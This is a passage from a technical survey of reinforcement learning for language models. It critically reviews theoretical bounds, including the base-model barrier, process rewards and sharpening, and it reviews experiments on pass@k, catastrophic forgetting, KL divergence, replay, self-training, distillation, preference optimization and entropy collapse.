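The likelihood quantile Q(ε) extends the analysis to all prompts. It is the value such that a fraction ε of prompts have a lower probability of a correct answer from the base model. Suppose the base model succeeds with probability 0.05 on 90 percent of prompts and with probability one in a million on the rest. Reducing the error to slightly above 10 percent then requires searching about 20 answers per prompt, but reducing it to 5 percent requires searching about a million.

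On the hardest prompts, the base model can do as badly as uniform guessing, which succeeds with probability k^(−N). Pre-training on n labelled examples can reduce the error to about 1/(γ²n). For any pre-training method that produces this kind of model, there are problems on which Q(ε) is at most k^(−N) for every ε below roughly that level. On these problems, reducing the error much further with outcome rewards, which score only complete answers, requires a number of scored answers that grows exponentially with N. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base-model barrier.

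Coverage here limits both the number of scores and the number of samples, whereas in Foster and colleagues' result it limits only the number of samples. The difference comes from the form of the reward. When rewards are linear in a few features, scoring even a poor answer helps predict the scores of other answers. An exact-match reward of 0 rules out only the answer that received it. Such a reward is exactly linear only if there are about as many features as there are possible answers.

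### Rewards for each step

Twenty tokens with two choices each can form 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 answers. If a verifier checks only complete answers, uniform guessing takes about a million attempts on average to find the correct one. If it checks every token, each token takes two guesses on average, so the whole answer takes 40.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that policy gradient can achieve the same reduction. Their process reward is 1 for a partial answer if every token so far is correct, and the learner redraws each token until it passes. The worst-case number of checks falls from about (k^N + 1/ε)/γ² to about (Nk + 1/ε)/γ². The base model then needs only a reasonable chance of producing each correct token after a correct beginning, rather than a reasonable chance of producing the whole answer.

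With process rewards, token probabilities no longer multiply, but a single very unlikely token is still a problem. If a base model gives each of 20 correct tokens a probability of 0.9, it succeeds 12 percent of the time and takes about eight complete answers to get one right. If one of those tokens has a probability of 0.001 instead, outcome rewards require about 7,400 complete answers and process rewards about 1,020 token checks. Without help from the base model, the worst-case bound for process rewards is Nk, which is 100 million for real text with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of 1,000 tokens.

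The theorem also assumes that every partial answer can be checked perfectly and that there is only one correct way to continue. In practice, solutions can be worded in many ways, and learned process reward models make mistakes. Foster and colleagues obtain a similar improvement while scoring only complete answers, but they must instead make the strong assumption that the value of a partial answer is essentially linear in known features. Their bound then depends on coverage per token, which can be as low as 2 when the coverage coefficient for whole answers is 2^N.

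Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu simulated the barrier with answers of 128 tokens and 32 choices per token. The inputs clustered around 32 centres, and the base model's success probability was below 10⁻¹² at four of them. After 4,000 steps with outcome rewards, the success probability was still close to zero at all four, while process rewards raised the average. The run with outcome rewards drew about 4 million answers, so it had almost no chance of sampling a correct one at those centres. It could have improved there only through transfer from other centres, which was limited because the inputs were nearly orthogonal.

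The comparison of Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems is less conclusive. Both models had an estimated success rate of zero on the hardest problems, but each estimate used only 64 answers. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time would still fail all 64 attempts more than half the time.

### Sharpening a model by its own judgement

Coverage also limits training in which a model judges its own answers. The solver-verifier equations describe how such training progresses, whereas Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, ask how many samples it needs. In their analysis, the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the base model. Sharpening trains the model to put most of its probability on the base model's top answer, meaning the complete answer to which the base model gives the highest probability.

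Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, can miss the most likely answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Three equally likely endings can follow A, while a single ending follows B 90 percent of the time. Greedy decoding starts with A and ends with an answer of probability 0.2, but the most likely answer starts with B and has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding always finds an answer whose probability exceeds one half, so training only has to raise the top answer's probability above that threshold.

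The coverage coefficient, C, is now the average over prompts of 1 divided by the top answer's probability. Huang and colleagues show that algorithms that sample from the base model and are given the probabilities of the sampled answers need at least about C·log M/ε² samples in the worst case, where M is the number of candidate models and ε is the share of prompts on which sharpening may fail. Filtered fine-tuning, which trains on the most likely of several answers to each prompt, needs close to this minimum. If the top answer has a probability of 0.01, a batch needs 299 samples to include it with 95 percent probability.

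Reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid the dependence on C. For softmax models with d features, Huang and colleagues prove a bound that is polynomial in d, even when C is exponential in d. The bound requires the top answer to lead every other answer by a fixed ratio, and the model class to have enough structure that some answers are informative about others. The learner must also be able to query the base model's probability for any answer, including answers the base model did not generate.

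The softmax example is less impressive than the exponential reduction in samples suggests. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the parameters by a constant would sharpen such a model directly, so the problem is hard only because the learner has no access to the parameters. The bound also limits the number of samples, not the running time. Foster and colleagues' hardness result later implied that, under the same conjecture, no efficient implementation of this exploration method exists for softmax models in general.

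None of these theorems guarantees correct answers. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, picking the most likely of up to 50 answers beat ordinary sampling for every model and task, but it did not always beat greedy decoding. Drawing more samples sometimes lowered accuracy, partly because short answers tend to be more probable and leave out useful reasoning. Filtered fine-tuning raised Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy over greedy decoding by 19 percent on the MATH problems and 2 percent on GSM8K. Those figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which favours the method.

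### Does repetition overcome a weak start?

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse repeated sharpening, in which each round uses the latest model's log-probabilities as the reward. Their κ₀, the starting model's coverage coefficient, is the same quantity as Huang and colleagues' C. For a single round with n samples, they give a worst-case failure rate of at least about √(κ₀·log M/n), which is Huang and colleagues' lower bound solved for ε.

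After T rounds, failure means that the model gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Ignoring logarithms, the share of prompts on which it fails is at most about

(1/(gδ√n)) · (1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2))

Here g is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and the runner-up. The constant c is the lowest probability that the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, each extra round divides the term containing κ₀ by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially and that additional rounds overcome the limits of a single round.

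The bound does not support that conclusion, because c includes the starting model and so still carries the coverage requirement. The average κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c, so the fading term is never larger than the permanent term 1/√c. Extra rounds can therefore improve the bound by at most a factor of two. If the starting model gives its top answer a probability of one in a million on some prompt, 1/√c is at least 1,000 after any number of rounds.

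The theorem also defines success as confidence in whatever the latest model prefers, so a model that gave the same reply to every prompt with certainty would count as a complete success. Accuracy can therefore fall while confidence rises, as with the self-selected answers in the solver-verifier model.

The results for outcome rewards and self-judged training do not contradict one another, since they define success differently and make different assumptions.

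| Result | What counts as success | What coverage limits | What can relax the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues | High reward with a KL penalty | Samples and running time, but not scores | Linear values for partial answers, which leave only a limit per token |
| Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu | The single correct answer | Scored answers | A reward for every step |
| Huang and colleagues, filtered fine-tuning | The base model's top answer | Samples | Exploration, under the conditions in the next row |
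| Huang and colleagues, exploration | The base model's top answer | Nothing in the sample count | A clear lead, a structured model class and probabilities for any answer |
| Fu and colleagues | The latest model's own top answer | The error bound, through c | Nothing, since c must stay well above zero |

### The pass@k dispute

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning takes language models beyond what their base models can do. Most of the evidence consists of pass@k scores. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With k = 256, that is 92 percent for p = 0.01 and 23 percent for p = 0.001. Average pass@256 therefore measures coverage, which is roughly the share of problems that the model solves more often than once in 256 attempts.

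In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with RLVR beat their base models on a single attempt, but that the base models caught up with or overtook them when each model was given many attempts. They inferred that the base model limits what the trained model can solve. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu cite a related finding by Karan and Du that sampling from a sharpened version of the base model can match or outperform reinforcement learning.

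Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. If training raises a model's success probability from 0.3 to 0.9 on one problem and lowers it from 0.01 to 0 on another, average pass@1 rises from 0.16 to 0.45, while average pass@256 falls from 0.96 to 0.5.

The base-model barrier explains why pass@256 might not rise, but not why it would fall. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) attributes the losses to problems that the base model solves between about 0.2 and 10 percent of the time. At a success rate of 1 percent, 92 percent of groups of eight answers contain no correct answer, so GRPO gets no signal from them. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems change the shared parameters and can make the rare correct answers even less likely.

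Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's guarantee requires the policy that generates the data to give the correct answer a probability of at least α throughout the run. Their algorithms meet this requirement by sampling from the frozen base model whenever the current model fails. Ordinary GRPO samples only from the current model, whose probability of giving the correct answer can fall during training, so the guarantee does not cover it.

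Zhou tested this explanation by drawing eight answers per problem from the frozen base model. If none was correct, Zhou replaced the GRPO loss on that problem with a penalty for moving away from the base model. This penalty can only preserve what the base model could already do. In three runs of Qwen2.5-7B on the Omni-MATH problems, this method gave higher pass@1 and better results at large k than ordinary GRPO with the same data and sampling budget. The comparison supports Zhou's explanation.

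Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to add new abilities using a teacher's solutions. They trained five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on three sets of mathematics problems. Ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. Their new method had three rounds, in each of which a model learned from teacher solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond its ability and then trained with GRPO. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models. One would expect this gain from the bounds if the teacher improved coverage and reinforcement learning amplified the improvement. But the new method also chose the training problems by difficulty, which may account for part of the gain.

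Other work reports that reinforcement learning can add abilities without a teacher. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information over many steps. After three rounds of training, the model's best of two attempts scored higher than the base model's best of 16, which *KARL* interprets as learning beyond what the base model knew. Sixteen attempts are too few to show this. Raising p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 0.05 to 0.5 on every problem would produce the same pattern. The pass@16 before training would be 56 percent and the pass@2 after it would be 75 percent, even though the base model could already solve every problem.

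*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides stronger evidence. On one family of programming puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. After several stages of reinforcement learning, it solved all of them. The 12,800 failures mean that its initial success probability was probably below about 0.02 percent on average, but not necessarily zero. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) notes that models have learned tasks with an initial pass@k of zero when the reward could be fine-grained. The theorem on process rewards allows for this, since partial credit can guide a model that never produces a complete solution.

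Whether reinforcement learning extends a base model's abilities also depends on the type of problem. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pre-training had not already covered the task well and the training problems were at the edge of the model's ability. The paper suggests that researchers disagree because sceptics mostly test mathematics and coding, which pre-training covers heavily, while many of the positive results come from synthetic tasks.

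*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about combining skills. When a model had learned the component skills separately, reinforcement learning produced a gap in pass@k that persisted up to 512 attempts. When supervised training had already included the combined task, the gap closed by 32 attempts, which suggests that reinforcement learning only made existing solutions more likely.

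Gains of this kind are compatible with the base-model barrier. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's model, all prompts share the same weights, so success on reachable prompts can make others reachable. Their lower bound applies to the hardest distributions, where too little transfers between prompts. It does not establish how common such distributions are in practice, and a base model's pass@k on a problem does not measure how much training on other problems would improve performance on it.

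Good coverage does not guarantee that a deep network will learn. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon* reports problems that models failed to learn even though some of their sampled answers earned a reward. Such failures cannot occur in the linear model, because the margin condition guarantees that one set of weights solves every prompt and linearity makes the loss convex.

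## Controlled comparisons of self-generated and fixed data

The sample-complexity bounds concern success on the training task. Many controlled comparisons of self-generated and fixed data measure catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities a model had before training. Ideally, such a comparison would change only the source of the data. But switching from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning also changes the loss function, the information in each training signal and often the step size, and any of these could cause a difference in forgetting.

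### Forgetting and distance from the base model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They compared reinforcement learning (GRPO with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty) with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts, using answers from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. They did dozens of runs with different settings to find the best trade-off each method could reach between accuracy on the new task and scores on six unrelated benchmarks. As accuracy on the new task rose, the benchmark scores barely changed under reinforcement learning but fell under supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

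To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small problem in which training can run to convergence. A three-layer network first learns to classify clothing images and handwritten digits. For digits, any label of the right parity counts as correct, so many different policies achieve perfect accuracy. The network then trains on digits alone and forgets some of the clothing. A quadratic curve in KL(π₀‖π), where π₀ is the base model and π the fine-tuned one, explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96) when KL was measured on the new task's inputs. Measures of weight change explained only 34 to 58 percent. For the language models, the KL curve explained 71 percent. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the unexplained variation to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy.

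The small problem also makes it possible to separate the effect of the training algorithm from that of the policy it produces. Networks trained with supervision on the perfectly accurate label distribution closest to the base model forgot less than those trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised training on samples from a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. A fixed dataset can therefore protect old abilities if its answers are close to what the base model would have produced.

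The chemistry experiment compared four objectives. GRPO and a version of REINFORCE that learns only from correct answers both use on-policy data, and they caused similarly little forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, a preference method that also penalizes wrong answers, both use fixed data, and they caused more. Learning from wrong answers therefore does not explain the difference. However, the fixed answers came from other models, so this comparison does not separate the effect of stale data from that of another model's data.

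The three-answer example shows why reinforcement learning might stay close to the base model. Suppose the base model gives the answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second and third are correct. The closest always-correct policy gives them probabilities of 0, 0.75 and 0.25, for a KL(π‖π₀) of 0.92. Training on labels that always give the third answer leads to a KL of 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient converges to the closest policy, but their proof treats policy gradient as repeated filtering with a nearly complete refit each time. Plain gradient steps eventually give the second answer all the probability, for a KL of 1.20, which is closer to the base model than training on the third answer but not as close as possible.

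### Old samples and fresh samples

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on the other tasks, which also included mathematics and two safety tests. The table compares GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B. Figures are in percentage points, and a negative drop means accuracy on the other tasks rose.

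| Model and training task | Supervised gain | Supervised drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

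A third method separates the effect of stale data from the effect of using another model's data. The initial model generates five answers to each prompt, and supervised fine-tuning runs for two epochs on the correct ones, which go out of date as soon as training starts. For Llama-3.2-1B, the drops were 6.9, 34.6 and 25.3 points on the three tasks, compared with 1.6, 0.3 and −0.6 for GRPO. Training on the model's own answers is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting.

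This result fits poorly with the theory in *RL's Razor*. A perfect fit to the base model's correct answers would give exactly the always-correct policy closest to the base, so this method should cause the least forgetting. Instead, the model's KL from the base was about 10 to 20 times as large as under GRPO. Five samples probably give too little information about a distribution over long texts, and repeated passes train the network on those particular texts. GRPO used each sample for a single update.

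Refreshing the samples once per epoch removed most of the forgetting. On IFEval and MMLU, two Qwen models trained this way roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with little or no forgetting. Supervised training on answers saved from a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself.

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of GRPO to see which ones mattered. Dropping the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models on IFEval. Models trained with plain REINFORCE also forgot little, but in some runs they learned much less. On Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B gained 7.5 points with REINFORCE and 60.4 with GRPO, so the low forgetting with REINFORCE there may partly reflect how little the model learned. Supervised models trained with a learning rate ten times lower also forgot less, but they did not reach the same accuracy on the new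 task even after ten epochs.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, KL from the base model predicted forgetting less well than in *RL's Razor*, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. For Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU, training on the model's own old answers gave a smaller KL than training on the larger model's answers (39 against 48) but a bigger drop (34.6 against 28.9). The pooled correlation may understate the link within each task, because KL values on Countdown were more than ten times those on IFEval. Each KL estimate also used only 100 examples.

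KL guarantees a limit on forgetting only when it is measured on the old tasks. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the reward lost on earlier tasks using the KL between the old and new policies on those tasks' prompts. For rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most the square root of half the KL, measured over whole answers. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 5 points (0.05) therefore requires a KL of at most 0.005, which is very strict for answers of hundreds of tokens. KL on the new task's prompts alone cannot provide such a bound, because forgetting depends on how training on one prompt changes the policy on others.

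Evidence on model size is mixed. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off under supervised fine-tuning at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on GSM8K and found that their safety and helpfulness rewards fell as KL from the starting model grew, but less for larger models.

### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence between a target p and a model q depends on which distribution supplies the samples. Forward KL, KL(p‖q), averages log(p/q) over samples from the target, so it heavily penalizes a model that misses something the target produces. Reverse KL, KL(q‖p), averages log(q/p) over the model's own samples, so it penalizes a model for producing what the target would not. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes forward KL to the source of its labels. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes reverse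 KL to the base model reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

Forward KL might therefore seem safer for old abilities, since it favours covering the whole target distribution. Chen and colleagues tested this on a target with two Gaussian peaks. The old peak lies at −3 and holds three quarters of the probability, and the new one lies at 3.5. They measured the overlap between the model and each peak on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model had a single peak, raising its overlap with the new peak by 0.9 reduced its overlap with the old peak by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL.

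The order reversed when the model started with two peaks, at −3.5 and 0.5. Forward KL lost 0.12 of the old overlap because it shifted probability away from the old peak. Reverse KL moved the second peak to the target and left the first largely intact. When the second peak had to travel 4 to 6 units instead of 3, reverse KL also caused forgetting. The simulation does not fully separate the effect of KL direction from that of step size, since the forward run that learned the new peak used a learning rate 15 times higher than the reverse run. At the same rate as reverse KL, forward KL failed to learn the new peak.

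Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turn this picture into theorems. The model gives a share b of its probability to the old behaviour and 1 − b to the new. In the simplest case, the two behaviours do not overlap and the model already represents both perfectly. Forward KL from new data alone is then −log(1 − b). It equals 1.39 at b = 0.75 and falls to zero at b = 0, so training removes the old behaviour entirely. Reverse KL to a mixture that contains a share a of the old behaviour is

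b·log(b/a) + (1 − b)·log((1 − b)/(1 − a))

which is lowest at b = a, so the old behaviour keeps its share.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that these two objectives differ in their targets as well as their directions. In this simple case, the target alone explains the different results, because forward KL to the same mixture is also lowest at b = a, and reverse KL to new data alone is infinite unless b = 0. In reinforcement learning, old behaviour enters the target through the KL penalty. The GRPO runs in *RL's Razor* had no such penalty and the models still forgot little, so the theorem does not explain those results.

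A further theorem shows that, under reverse KL, an old peak that is already correct moves only because some samples could plausibly belong to either peak. For Gaussians of equal width whose centres are d standard deviations apart, the overlap that controls this movement is exp(−d²/8), which is 0.61 at d = 2 and 0.01 at d = 6. New behaviour that differs clearly from the old therefore does little damage to the old peak.

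### Separating data source, direction and learning rate

A distillation experiment can vary the direction of the KL divergence and the source of the text independently, because a teacher can assign token probabilities to any text. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* trained Llama-3.2-1B students with Llama-3.1-8B teachers on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. It varied the source of the text (student or teacher), the per-token loss (forward or reverse KL) and the learning rate (1 × 10⁻⁵ or 5 × 10⁻⁵).

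Forgetting depended on the learning rate. Average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one, regardless of which model wrote the text. The direction of KL mattered more for task accuracy, which was 71 to 73 percent in all forward-KL runs and 35 to 72 percent in the reverse-KL runs. On-policy text helped students solve harder versions of the arithmetic task, but this advantage did not reliably persist after later reinforcement learning.

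Students with the same teacher have the same target policy, whichever text they train on. If the final policy determines forgetting, as Shenfeld and colleagues argue, they should forget about equally. The experiment does count against the stronger claim that sampling from the current model protects against forgetting by itself. It also shows that a model can learn at a low learning rate, whereas a low rate prevented learning in Chen and colleagues' supervised runs. This may be because the teacher supplied a full distribution over the next token, while ordinary fine-tuning uses a single example token.

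The same experiment bears on the claim that reinforcement learning changes only a small fraction of a model's parameters. At the lower learning rate, 85 to 90 percent of the parameters barely changed, compared with 52 to 60 percent at the higher rate. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the apparent sparsity of updates in their own runs to bfloat16, a low-precision number format that rounds away small changes. In a 32-bit format, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

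### Replaying old data

In Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's model, replaying old data during supervised training makes the old behaviour settle at that data's share of the training set instead of disappearing. Under reverse KL to the mixture, replay does not change the optimum but makes small batches more reliable. Without replay, if old behaviour makes up 5 percent of the model's outputs, 19 percent of batches of 32 contain none of it, and updates on those batches resemble training on new data alone.

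Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, give experimental evidence for replay. They saved the successful answers from GRPO runs on logic puzzles, mathematics and coding, using models with up to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of each starting model on these answers, either in their original order or shuffled. They measured forgetting on each prompt as the gap between the best success rate so far and the current one.

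Training in the original order caused more forgetting than training in shuffled order in all six combinations of model and task. For Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, the average gap was 7.9 points in the original order and 3.6 points when shuffled, and pass@64 was 51.9 percent in the original order and 59.4 percent when shuffled. Since both runs used the same answers and the same loss, the difference must come from the order. However, both the prompts that give a signal and the model's answers to them change over a GRPO run. Shuffling removes both trends at once, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

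Shuffling requires answers that a live run has not yet generated, so Shen and colleagues instead tested replay, which adds an equal-sized batch of earlier successes to each step. Replay reduced forgetting in all six cases, by 0.8 to 6.9 points, and raised pass@64 by 0.7 to 7.2 points. Pass@1 rose in three cases and fell in three. Replay also doubled the number of examples per step, which may account for part of the benefit. In GRPO itself, replay reduced forgetting too, and final pass@1 was similar or higher.

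These results are compatible with *Retaining by Doing* because Chen and colleagues measured forgetting on other tasks, whereas Shen and colleagues measured it on the kind of problem the model was training on. A model can keep unrelated abilities while forgetting how to solve some problems of the kind it is training on.

### Unfiltered self-training of OLMo-2

Experiments on model collapse have mostly used small models. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) used OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, whose pretraining data are public. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens and then continued pretraining on them. It generated each text either with no prefix or with a prefix of 3 or 64 tokens from real text. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks.

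| Model and prefix | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7B, 3 tokens | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 |
| 7B, 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| 13B, none | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13B, 3 tokens | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| 13B, 64 tokens | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

The differences are small and have no error bars, but the average fell in every round of all six sequences. Perplexity on the original corpus was also worse after three rounds in every case. The only clear improvement, a fall in perplexity from 9.61 to 9.32 in the 13B model after one round without a prefix, is not reliable because the same comparison in the paper's control experiment showed a rise from 10.50 to 10.60.

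The control replaced the model's text with a billion tokens of real text and kept the other settings the same. With text from OLMo-2's second pretraining stage, the 7B average rose to 60.6, while the 13B average stayed at 65.3. The training settings therefore did not cause the decline. However, the 13B model's lack of gain from its own text is less informative, because it did not gain from real text either. With text from the first stage, the 7B average rose to 66.3, above the 13B model's starting score, which is hard to believe as the effect of more of the same kind of text.

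Nakamura and colleagues also had the 7B model write three times as much text and kept only the third of it with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. None of these filters raised the average above 59.9. All of them relied on the model's own probabilities, so they added no outside information. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement depends on outside intelligence in the pipeline. Their conclusion agrees with the theory of verifiers, but they did not test an outside verifier.

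### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation adds outside information by having a teacher score the student's own text. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that, for this to succeed, the teacher should reason similarly to the student and have abilities that the student's earlier training did not provide.

The experiment for the first condition compared two 4-billion-parameter teachers for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Their test scores were broadly similar. One was the standard Qwen3-4B model, and the other was its base model trained with GRPO. The student learned more from the GRPO teacher, whose most likely tokens overlapped more with the student's at the start. The overlap later became similar for both teachers, but the difference in the student's accuracy remained.

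For the second condition, Li and colleagues compared teachers before and after extra reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-1.5B gained little from R1-Distill-7B, a larger model from the same training pipeline, and much more from a version of the 7B model with the extra training. However, the better teacher also had higher scores, and they did not measure new abilities independently of how well distillation worked.

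In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained JustRL-1.5B, which is R1-Distill-1.5B after reinforcement learning, with the original R1-Distill-1.5B as its teacher. The student lost almost exactly what reinforcement learning had added. This is unsurprising, because the loss rewards agreement with the teacher regardless of correctness. However, using R1-Distill-7B as the teacher lowered the student's score to about the same level, even though R1-Distill-7B had scored slightly higher than the student, so a better score does not make a model a better teacher.

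*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also found that the strongest teacher was not the most effective. It attributes success to whether the teacher's token scores distinguish the student's correct answers from its wrong ones. Li and colleagues' data are evidence against a simple version of this explanation, because a correct answer received a higher average score than a wrong one 73 percent of the time with a successful teacher and 75 percent with a failing one.

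Supervised training on 200,000 of the teacher's answers made later on-policy distillation more effective. Li and colleagues attribute this to greater similarity between student and teacher, but the student also received more training and more information from the teacher. On-policy distillation can benefit from off-policy data, just as policy gradient can benefit from a short supervised phase.

The teacher's advice also becomes less useful as the student's text grows longer. When the teacher took over a student's answer after 1,000 tokens, it was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student, compared with 2 points after 16,000 tokens. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, also find that the usual update is fragile on long outputs, although they prove a much tighter worst-case bound on its variance than on the exact gradient's.

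The choice of prompts also affects accuracy. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restricted distillation to competition mathematics problems that the student failed. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations of Qwen-3 and Phi-4 models, even though the KL to the teacher kept falling. When training was not concentrated on failures, the same pipeline raised accuracy by 4.6 points. Training on failed problems may reduce accuracy because the teacher mostly scores continuations of reasoning that has already gone wrong.

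### Preference optimization

Direct preference optimization can use pairs of answers from a fixed dataset or from the current model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two sources over two rounds of training, with UltraFeedback as the fixed dataset. The same preference model, PairRM, chose the better answer in every pair from both sources. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length, in percent.

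| Model | Start | One round, fixed | One round, on-policy | Fixed, then fixed | Fixed, then on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 |

Llama-3, which had already gone through extensive post-training, did better with its own (on-policy) answers than with fixed ones. Zephyr gained more from fixed answers at first, but after one round of training on them it gained more from its own. Phi-2 did slightly better with fixed answers throughout, though its changes were small.

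Sun and colleagues propose that a model first needs diverse answers to learn what people prefer, then high-quality answers to refine its behaviour. A similar possible explanation is limited coverage. If a model rarely writes a good answer, comparing two of its own answers mostly teaches it to prefer one poor answer to another.

The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the fixed and on-policy answers differ in quality, variety and how likely the model is to produce them. But it does show that the best source of data can change during training. Any advantage of on-policy data in preference optimization therefore depends on the model's starting point, even when the loss and the source of the labels stay the same.

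## Measured entropy, diversity and collapse in reinforcement-learning runs

Comparing a model before and after training does not show how it changed in between, so researchers commonly log token entropy at every training step. Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over the tokens the model generates. Researchers can use these logs, along with accuracy and answer length, to check the theories against what happens during a run.

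### A law linking entropy and reward

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems, with no entropy bonus or KL penalty. Token entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy on held-out problems rose and then levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 steps accounted for 73 percent of the drop in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in accuracy, and the first 800 steps accounted for more than 90 percent of both.

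They found that accuracy R and token entropy H followed the curve

R = −a·exp(H) + b

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. At zero entropy exp(H) is 1, so the curve has a ceiling of b − a. GRPO and two other algorithms gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B, and a and b varied smoothly with model size. Coefficients fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding.

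The law has no time variable, so it gives the accuracy at a known entropy but not how soon a run will reach that entropy. At low entropy, exp(H) is close to 1 + H, so the curve is nearly a straight line. A straight line fits any two quantities that approach their limits at the same pace, as these did, so the good fit is weak evidence that the drop in entropy caused the gain in accuracy.

### The covariance formula

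The same paper explains the fall in entropy with a formula for softmax policies. Let action a have logit z_a and probability p_a, so that H = −Σ p_a log p_a. A small increase in z_a raises p_a at the rate p_a(1 − p_a) and lowers every other p_b at the rate p_a p_b. Substituting these rates into H gives

dH/dz_a = −p_a(log p_a + H)

An update that changes every logit by Δz_a therefore changes the entropy by about

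ΔH ≈ −Σ p_a(log p_a + H)Δz_a = −Cov(log p, Δz)

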